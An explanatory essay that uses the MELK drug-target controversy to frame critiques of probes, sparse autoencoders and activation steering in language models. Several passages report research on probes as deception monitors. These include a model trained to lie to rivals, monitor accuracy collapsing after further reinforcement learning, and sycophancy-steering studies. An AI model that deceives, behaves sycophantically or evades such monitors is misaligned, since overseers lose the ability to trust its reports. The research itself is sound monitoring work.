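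They tested seven guides against MELK in each of 13 cancer cell lines. In each test, some of the cells in a dish carried the guide and the rest did not. If a guide disables a gene that cells need, the cells carrying that guide should become a smaller share of the dish. In seven breast cancer lines, guides against two essential genes reduced this share 5- to 100-fold, while guides against a harmless stretch of DNA typically reduced it 1.2- to 2-fold. No MELK guide reduced it more than 2.5-fold. The other six lines showed the same pattern. The method could therefore detect essential genes, and targeting MELK did not have the effect that targeting an essential gene did.

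Lin and colleagues then gave OTS167 to cells with a disrupted MELK gene. In one breast cancer line, halving the growth of these cells took an average of 11 nM of the drug, compared with 10 nM for control cells. Lines with no detectable MELK were as sensitive as the controls, so OTS167 must have been stopping their growth without acting through MELK.

In *MELK is not necessary for the proliferation of basal-like breast cancer cells*, Huang, Seo and colleagues (2017), who included several of the researchers behind the 2014 paper, developed a more selective inhibitor, HTH-01-091. OTS167 almost completely blocked 67% of about 140 enzymes in the same family as MELK, compared with 4% for HTH-01-091 at the same concentration. In one basal-like line, OTS167 halved growth at 14 nM, but HTH-01-091 needed about 4,000 nM. Because OTS167 is also about 20 times as potent against MELK, this comparison left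 open whether the cells needed MELK, so they knocked out the gene in that line. The cells grew at the normal rate and remained as sensitive as before to both drugs.

A knockout line takes a long time to grow from a single cell, and the cells might adapt to the loss in the meantime. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues replaced the natural MELK with a tagged version that cells destroy when given a certain compound. The compound removed most of the tagged MELK within four hours. Of the 7,270 proteins they measured, only the tagged MELK fell significantly. The cells still grew normally over nine days.

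### Why the earlier evidence misled

Huang and colleagues also repeated the knockdown experiments, using two interfering RNAs from the earlier work and a third with a different sequence. All three lowered MELK and slowed growth. They then added the same RNAs to cells whose MELK gene they had already knocked out, and growth slowed by almost the same amount. Since these cells had no MELK left to lower, the RNAs must have been acting on something else. The team also tried CRISPR interference, which doesn't cut the DNA but stops the cell from copying a gene into RNA. It lowered MELK about as much as the interfering RNAs had, but did not significantly slow growth.

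Cell growth depends on many genes, as Settleman and colleagues point out, so an RNA can slow it by hitting any of them. Three different RNAs can therefore have the same side effect, though this surprised Huang and colleagues. Some genes are also unusually easy to hit by accident. Lin and colleagues cite a search for genes involved in a cell-division checkpoint, in which all 34 top-scoring RNAs had lowered the same unintended protein, Mad2.

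The successful rescue is harder to explain. Huang and colleagues suggest that one of the RNAs also suppresses a second gene, and that cells can cope with losing either gene but not both. The table compares this explanation with two simpler ones.

| Experiment | Observed growth | If cells need MELK | If the RNA acts only through another gene | If cells need at least one of the two genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
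| RNA added | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| RNA added, MELK restored | Normal | Normal | Slow | Normal |
| MELK knocked out | Normal | Slow | Normal | Normal |
| MELK knocked out, RNA added | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow |

Only the two-gene explanation matches all four results. It remains a hypothesis, because Huang and colleagues devised it to fit these results and did not identify the second gene. Adaptation alone would not explain the results, because an RNA that acted only on MELK should not have slowed knockout cells that had adapted to losing MELK.

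MELK was linked to poor prognosis because cells make more of it when they divide, and fast-dividing tumours tend to be more dangerous. In *MELK expression correlates with tumor mitotic activity*, Giuliano, Lin and colleagues (2018) examined 15 groups of breast cancer patients. High MELK predicted a poor outcome in 14 of the groups, but in only 2 once the researchers had accounted for five other markers of cell division.

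### The original authors' reply

Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Correction*, acknowledged that their interfering RNAs had substantial off-target effects but stood by their conclusion that MELK plays a role in cancer growth. They argued that the rescue showed losing MELK was at least part of the cause. They also reported that the result depended on how densely the cells grew. Using cells and guides from Lin's group, they found that MELK was dispensable when they started with 25,000 cells per well, but that disrupting it impaired growth when they started with 250.

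They also found that some of their knockout lines grew as fast as the original cells, while others grew much more slowly. They think growing a line from a single cell favours cells that never needed MELK or have adapted to its loss.

A month earlier, Giuliano and colleagues had published experiments relevant to both arguments. Their knockout cells formed colonies at low density just as well as control cells did. They also gave both groups HTH-01-091, at a dose that eliminated nearly all MELK from the controls. If the knockout cells had adapted to losing MELK, its sudden loss should have harmed the controls, but it did not. However, the controls had also grown from single cells, so the same selection could have affected them. In another test, which did not use single-cell lines, cells with disrupted MELK formed tumours in mice at least as fast as controls. Each injection contained five million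 cells, so this test is weak evidence about growth at low density.

Reviewers still disagree about how much of the original claim holds. *The role of MELK in cancer* (Jangir, Patidar and colleagues, 2026) concludes that MELK is not universally essential but may matter under particular conditions. It cites low-density experiments in which both RNA interference and CRISPR impaired growth, along with the contrary result from Giuliano and colleagues. *Maternal Embryonic Leucine Zipper Kinase (MELK) in Cancer* (Alzeer and Al-Lahham, 2026) gives more weight to the rescue result, which it says the knockout studies never addressed. That criticism overlooks the two-gene hypothesis. The review also cites a study in which knocking out MELK slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. There is strong evidence that most of the cancer lines tested do not need MELK under ordinary laboratory conditions, but MELK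 may still have a narrower role.

Jangir and colleagues report that a trial of OTS167 in blood cancers ended in 2021 because it recruited too few patients, and that a breast cancer trial is still recruiting. Even a successful trial would not validate MELK as a target, since the drug works on cells that lack it. If the drug were approved, an analysis of relative success that sorted drugs by their intended targets could still count the approval as evidence for MELK.

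### Four checks on a drug target

Measuring MELK protein after an intervention may not show whether the intervention reached its target. Cells that stop dividing make less MELK, so any treatment that stops division will lower MELK, even if it acts on something else. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by sequencing the DNA where Cas9 should have cut. In a typical sample, about 80% of the copies had changed.

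Testing whether a drug's effect vanishes when its target is absent requires cells that differ only in the target, whereas the 2012 paper compared different cancer lines. Lin and colleagues later extended the test to other drugs. *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* reports that they tested ten drugs designed to act on six proteins. *Changing the Landscape of Solid Tumor Therapy from Apoptosis-Promoting to Apoptosis-Inhibiting Strategies* reports that every drug they tested had off-target effects.

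If the effect persists without the target, the drug has another way of producing it, though the intended target might still contribute in unmodified cells. Huang and colleagues describe a stricter test: altering the target so that the drug can no longer block it. If the altered cells survive, the drug was working through that target.

**Does a second tool with different side effects give the same result?** Of the 19 papers that reported success with a MELK inhibitor, 15 used OTS167, so all 15 could share the same error. CRISPR and RNA interference can both hit the wrong genes, but Lin and colleagues consider them unlikely to hit the same ones. Agreement between CRISPR and RNA interference would therefore have been more convincing than another paper using OTS167.

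**Does restoring the target restore the behaviour?** A successful rescue shows that losing the target contributed to the effect, but the loss might be harmless without the tool's side effects. If the two-gene explanation for MELK is right, for example, a drug that blocked only MELK would leave the tumour growing.

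## Correlational evidence from probes and sparse autoencoders

Evidence from probes and sparse autoencoders is correlational because both methods describe a network's activations without changing them. The link between high MELK levels and poor outcomes is also correlational.

### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe for sentiment, a researcher collects texts with known labels, runs the network on each one and stores the activation $h$ at a chosen layer, often at the last token. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the label $c$ is 1 (positive) as

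$$p(c = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the vector $w$ and the number $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible, while the network stays fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts, measuring either accuracy or AUROC, the probability that a random positive text gets a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

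A high score shows that a probe of this form can decode the property from activations like these. It doesn't establish how the network does its task, although Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers have sometimes read it as evidence of this. The probe may have learned to compute the property from activations that only identify the words. The activations may carry the property from the input, as they do in the randomly initialised copies of BERT. The labels may coincide with another property in the data. Even if the network represents the property, it may not use it for the task.

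### The probing critiques of 2018 to 2022

Researchers worked through these explanations between 2018 and 2022, mostly with probes for grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe to predict a label randomly assigned to each word, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. The network could not have learned these labels in its own training, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised each word's label. If a probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 70% on random labels, the 25-point gap is better evidence than the 95%. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes had larger gaps than small neural network probes with similar accuracy on parts of speech.

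This control has weaknesses. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that each word has only one label in the control task, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on arbitrary labels dropped substantially when the network had random weights. The control therefore also measures how well the activations preserve each word's identity. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, used a simpler safeguard. It tested the probe only on words that were not in the training set, so memorised labels were useless.

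Even a probe that passes these controls may detect information that the network doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained some networks on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as verb tense, and others on tasks that didn't. When they trained the networks' word representations from scratch, probes found the property about equally well in both groups.

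Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the directions that linear probes could use to decode a property and measured how much worse the network became at predicting words. Probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the size of this drop (P = 0.871). They compared only six properties, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but high probe accuracy clearly did not guarantee that a property mattered for word prediction.

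### When two labels coincide

A probe can also pass every test on familiar data and still track a different property from the one its name suggests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this with a game. The model received a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its prompt and had to report it to an ally or a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

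On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these trials could be tracking either. On rival trials they are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of $A$ for the true bit has an AUROC of $1 - A$ for the prescribed answer. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Someone who believed they were truth probes might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

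Probes trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still contained the information. However, these probes had about twice as many training examples, and because the bit appeared in the prompt, they may have detected only a copy of the input.

Testing on more ally trials would not have exposed the problem. In a related experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were 100% accurate on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. A useful held-out test has to include cases where the competing labels differ, and researchers can only design such a test for alternatives they have thought of.

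### Training a sparse autoencoder

A probe requires labels for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a list $z$ of feature activations, and a decoder, which uses this list to reconstruct the original:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

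ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Entry $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, and column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is that feature's direction. In the standard version, training minimises the average over many activations of

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by $\lambda$, which keeps most activations at zero. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. TopK, for example, keeps only the $k$ most active features for each input.

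Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of a typical size on the small model Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs represented each activation, a vector of 2,304 numbers, using a dictionary of 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at once.

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average activation. A high value shows that a few directions at a time can rebuild the activation, though very different directions might do so equally well. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

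When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Explained variance therefore didn't distinguish TopK from the designs that recovered far fewer true features.

### Labelling the features

A dictionary of 73,728 features is too large to inspect by hand, so researchers have a language model label the features. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated a feature and asked for a short label. They then gave a second copy of the model the label, 50 passages that activated the feature, and 50 random passages that didn't. The label's score was the share of passages that the second copy classified correctly. Other methods ask the scoring model to identify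 the exact tokens that activate the feature, or to predict how strongly each token activates it.

A high score shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, but the label may still be too broad. If a feature responds only to rugby, the label "sport" will score well, because few random passages are about any sport. A label may also describe only the strongest activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports significantly lower scores on random text than on a mixture that included the most activating passages, though its features still scored higher than the alternatives tested. Even if a label is accurate, the network may not use the feature.

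Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the scores given to SAE feature labels depend on anything the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same average and spread, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and labelled the features. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When they instead gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

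The random networks probably scored well because they still turned the same word into similar activations, which gave the SAE consistent patterns to find. Their features tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that it had learned something more abstract, but the label scores didn't reflect this. Other measures separate trained from random networks more clearly. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs from a trained network had only slightly higher label scores than SAEs from a random one, but were much better at isolating known concepts in individual features.

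Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. Their best-performing baseline started with random feature directions and kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point during training. Its label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. However, this baseline is only partly random, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach 0.6 with any target at right angles to that point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

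SAEs with completely fixed random directions explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for normally trained SAEs. They also scored 0.57 to 0.62 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs. But the single feature that best predicted a concept was equally accurate in both kinds of SAE, at 0.70. Among 73,728 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Genome-wide association studies use a strict significance threshold to guard against the same problem.

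### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Even without chance matches, the training objective can favour features that the network doesn't use as units. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular unit vectors, and an activation is their sum. A dictionary with a feature for each needs two feature activations of 1 to reconstruct it, so $\lVert z \rVert_1 = 2$. A single "blue square" feature can reconstruct it with $\lVert z \rVert_1 = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The penalty is lower, so a dictionary with enough room will tend to include the combination even if later layers use colour and shape independently.

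Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs of eight sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They compared an SAE with 1,536 features to one with 768, and counted two features as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the larger SAE, 657 features (43%) had no match in the smaller one, including a feature that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched features to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they carried information it had missed. SAEs of the same size matched on 94% of features, although how well features survive retraining is a separate question.

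Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. This second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Still, whether a model has "an Einstein feature" depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Ablating that feature is a different intervention from ablating its parts in a smaller dictionary, and may give a different result.

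### Comparing what predicts with what causes

In 2026, several groups measured how far directions that predict a behaviour also control it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements as true or false but to answer incorrectly. A truth probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by alignment with this probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and then by gradient, which measures how much a small change in the feature would shift the difference between the "True" and "False" logits. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

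The researchers ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. The shared set contains features that ranked highly in both lists.

| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
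| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score about three times as much as the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. The figure of up to 27% for shared features in the paper's abstract comes from a larger set of 54.

The first row of the table complicates the paper's title. Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in that row by how much they contributed to the probe's score, taking into account how active each feature was. They didn't use the model's answers to choose the features, yet this set flipped the most answers. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The probe had therefore found something causal, and the simpler ranking obscured it by including features that align with the probe direction but are rarely active. In a run with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", so the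 ablation mainly biased the model towards "False" rather than making it honest.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions instead of individual features:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, $\Sigma_W$ measures how activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ points along the mean difference. As $\lambda$ shrinks, $w_\lambda$ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within a class, because that variation makes the classes harder to separate.

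A small example shows why a probe that classifies well can steer badly. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and a concept raises both by 1. Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 0.01. With $\lambda = 0$, the best separating direction is proportional to $(1, 100)$, so it almost ignores the first coordinate. If later layers use mainly the first coordinate, adding this direction will have little effect on the output. Adding the mean difference, $(1, 1)$, will have much more.

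Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment directions in three models, comparing them at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had only 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as well as the mean difference. A direction that barely classifies can therefore steer much better than one that classifies well. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, but the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

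Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain part of the gap by breaking down the effect of a small push $v$. Let $Jv$ be the resulting change in the logits, and let $r$ be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The change in the total probability of the concept's tokens is approximately

$$\sigma_p(Jv) \times \sigma_p(r) \times \mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

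where $\sigma_p$ and $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability. The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the output at all. The second, responsiveness, is small when the context makes the concept very unlikely or already almost certain. The third, alignment, is whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others. A probe's accuracy doesn't measure any of the three.

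Across four models and 50 concepts, probe directions had 38% more capacity than random directions, while mean differences had 90% more. Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the most capacity. Median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore also available in directions that affect the output, but ordinary probe training does not select for them. The new probes often steered about as well as the mean difference, which is much simpler to compute.

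A probe is also a poor check on whether an intervention has worked. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tried to reduce the errors that speech recognition models make for some groups of speakers. In one test, they shifted a model's activations for male speakers towards those for female speakers. A probe at the next layer then classified 99.87% of the clips as female, up from 8.09%, but the share of words with errors rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%.

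### Choosing candidates and monitoring

Correlational evidence is still useful for deciding what to test. Tiwari and colleagues' two top-16 lists shared only two features, but two random lists would share about 0.02 on average. Ablating the top features from even the cruder probe-based ranking flipped several times as many answers as ablating random features. A researcher who can ablate only a few dozen of 16,384 features should therefore start with those that contribute most to a probe's score.

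Probes are less reliable for choosing a layer. Bourrel and colleagues compared each layer's probe accuracy with the benefit of steering at that layer. The correlation was 0.004 for speakers' sex in the speech model Whisper and 0.64 for age in another model, HuBERT. A low probe score is also a weak reason to rule out a layer, because the network may store the property in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

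Monitoring may require only prediction. A doctor could have used high MELK levels as a warning sign even if blocking MELK would not have helped anyone. Similarly, a probe can be useful for detecting deception without identifying its cause. Probes take little compute to run and require no change to the model. Jayabahu cites earlier work in which probes trained on simple honest and deceptive instructions detected strategic deception in new settings with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

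A monitor does need the correlation to hold wherever the monitor is used, and further training can break that correlation. Jayabahu also cites a study in which the probes' average AUROC on unfamiliar data fell to 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning that had not targeted the probes. A monitor based on features that the model needs for the behaviour might stay more accurate after such training, since the model could not easily lose those features and keep the behaviour, but none of these experiments tested that.

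## Steering: adding a direction to the activations

Unlike probing, steering changes what the network computes. If the steered output differs from the output of an unsteered run, the added direction caused the difference. It is much harder to infer from this how the network produces the behaviour without steering.

### The procedure

Researchers most often obtain a direction by comparing activations on paired texts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did this for 36 behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta. For each behaviour they had questions $x_i$ with one answer that showed the behaviour, $y_i^+$, and one that didn't, $y_i^-$. They ran the model on each question with each answer appended, recorded the activation at the answer token in layer 13, and averaged the differences over 250 questions:

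$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-) \right]$$

A researcher can instead use the decoder direction of a sparse autoencoder feature or the weight vector of a linear probe, though probes that classify well may steer badly. The researcher then adds $\alpha v$ to the activation at the chosen layer. To measure the result, researchers compare the logits of two answers, or have a language model judge whether the generated text is still coherent and how strongly it shows the behaviour.

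The strength $\alpha$ has no natural unit. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the same range of strength settings pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24 as at layer 22, and the text became incoherent. Researchers therefore often choose the strength by its results. For each feature it steered with, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used the highest strength that kept the model's incoherence score at or below 10%.

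### What a positive result establishes

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the usual interpretation of a positive result. If moving activations along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, this is evidence that the corresponding representation causally influences the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues conclude only that the researcher has found a way to control the behaviour. The model may not use the direction on ordinary inputs, other directions may work just as well, and the same intervention may also change other behaviours.

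### Random directions as controls

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the output, so researchers compare their direction with random ones. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They added the probe's weight vector, scaled by $\alpha$, to the activations of Qwen2-7B-Instruct. As $\alpha$ rose from −5 to 5, the error rate on 617 held-out questions fell from 0.61 to 0.52, a swing of 9.1 percentage points. The swing was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for a direction perpendicular to the probe's.

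A single random direction might be unusually weak, so it is better to use many. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users), used ten. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used 320 to test an anti-sycophancy direction in Qwen3-14B. Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so for a fairer comparison, *SteerCheck* also adjusted the vectors' strengths until they all changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text by the same amount.

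The anti-sycophancy direction shifted the logit difference by 4.23, more than any of the random directions did. The random directions shifted it by 1.12 on average, so an arbitrary direction that disturbed the model equally would have produced about a quarter of the effect.

Comparing a steering vector with random directions can show that its effect depends on direction, but not how precisely, because random directions are almost perpendicular to the vector. Luo and colleagues also tested directions partly aligned with the original vector. Those with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%, so many quite different vectors would have passed the random-direction test.

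Some of these vectors came from a seemingly stricter control, in which Luo and colleagues randomly swapped the positive and negative labels within pairs and recomputed the average difference. This should remove the concept, yet a quarter of the new vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. The pairs' difference vectors shared a component that random swaps rarely cancelled completely. Once the researchers had scaled the averaged vectors back up, the remainder could still steer the model. Four of the 320 vectors had a larger effect than the original. The experiment covered one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

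### Whether the model uses the direction itself

A direction that outperforms every control may still change the output through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) checked for this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* by training 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited a model's internal value for part of the current state, leaving the written text unchanged.

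If the model was using this value, it should have applied the next move to the edited state. A Qwen model did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. The edit had therefore changed a value that the model used in later computation, rather than just making one answer more likely.

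Shih and colleagues then tested a common steering method, which averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. In the first version of the task, the resulting vector produced the intended next state in 64% of held-out cases, but at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of activation space that held the state. The output alone would not have distinguished the two interventions.

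They also steered Qwen to change verbs from present to past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt contained examples of the task with the answers shuffled, so that the model couldn't infer what to do. If steering recreates the state that correct examples would produce, copying in the activation from a prompt with correct examples should work too. Copying it at one layer produced less than 2% of the improvement that came from copying it at that layer and all later ones. The steering vectors produced 54% of that improvement in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations on the shuffled and correct prompts. When the researchers shrank them to the length of that difference, the vectors had almost no effect.

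Later layers might still convert such a vector into a state the model normally uses. Shih and colleagues also chose these two settings because steering worked well there, so the experiment doesn't show how common the mismatch is. Other work also suggests that steering can produce this kind of mismatch. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that popular steering methods do not reproduce how a prompt changes activations, and that varying the strength between tokens improved steering. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), activations for different number distributions lay along a curve. Steering in a straight line between two points on the curve gave predictions unlike the intended distribution, while following the curve kept them much closer.

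### Whether the direction is unique

A steering vector is identifiable if no other direction has the same effect on the outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors never meet this condition without further assumptions. For a small $\alpha$, steering changes the logits by approximately $\alpha J v$. The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, records how much each logit changes per unit of change in each coordinate of the activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then

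$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Any multiple of $v_0$ would work as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The algebra is correct, but its consequences are limited. The extra part $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, so the equivalent vectors are like pills with the same active ingredient and different fillers. The Jacobian also depends on the prompt. Suppose an activation has three coordinates and the logits depend only on the first two on one prompt. Then $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 5)$ have the same effect on that prompt. The logits may also depend on the third coordinate on another prompt, where the two vectors will have different effects. Two vectors are interchangeable on every prompt only if their difference has no effect on any prompt, and the proof assumes that such a difference exists.

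To support this assumption, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations vary across 200 prompts. They found significant variation in only 57 to 139 dimensions, depending on the model and layer, and treated the rest as inert. But 200 prompts can show variation in at most 199 dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so at least 95% of them would have shown no variation regardless of how the network behaves. A direction along which activations rarely vary may also have a strong effect when added to them.

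They then tested steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector and had classifiers score the resulting text for the trait. Scores with and without the random vector differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, which is negligible by convention. They also compared each steering vector with one from a different extraction method. The paired vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Similar scores are informative only if both vectors moved the scores well away from the unsteered level.

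The logits give a different result from the classifiers. In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath added perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector, and these moved the next-token logits 54% to 105% as far as the steering vector did. Inert vectors would not have moved the logits at all, so the scores probably agreed mostly because the classifiers were too coarse to detect the difference.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding a perpendicular vector to $v$ changed the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing $v$ with a random vector. However, replacing $v$ with a perpendicular vector of the same length moves the activation $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as adding that vector to $v$. If the logits responded equally to every direction, the ratio of the two changes would be $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. All five ratios for Qwen are within 0.04 of that value.

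The evidence is better for a more practical kind of non-uniqueness, in which different vectors do equally well on the researcher's chosen measure. Braun and colleagues derived vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors' pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but all seven kinds performed about equally well. A researcher whose vector controls formality therefore needs other evidence to call it *the* formality direction.

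### How well steering transfers across inputs

Steering can have the intended effect on average but fail in many individual cases. Braun and colleagues found that it made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions they tested, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Steering worked best where the activation differences between paired answers pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer study of the same data, suggests that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

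Even when a behaviour generally responds well to steering, researchers can't tell from that which inputs will respond. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to steer the model on each input before a concept appeared in the text. They also computed how each input's activation changed when the prompt asked for the concept. Inputs with similar changes did not tend to need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034). They argue that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions must overlap. On this account, the same total change can come from different mixtures of concepts, which respond differently to steering. The result fits this explanation, but noisy measurements could also have hidden a correlation.

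A vector may also fail on new data. Luo and colleagues tested anti-sycophancy steering on a new set of 1,024 factual claims. It reliably shifted the logits as intended in only one of three models and did not improve accuracy in any of them.

In another test they used 64 facts and two versions of each prompt, one in which the user proposed a wrong answer and one in which the user was right. They tested two models and scored each model's answers in two ways. In all four cases steering made the model favour the correct answer more when the user was wrong, which is what a study of sycophancy would normally report. But in three of the four it made the model favour the correct answer less when the user was right. The vector may have made the models more likely to contradict the user, whether or not the user was right. When people rated the models' free-form answers, the results were better for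 one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Steering increased its share of correct answers by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and did not reduce it when the user was right.

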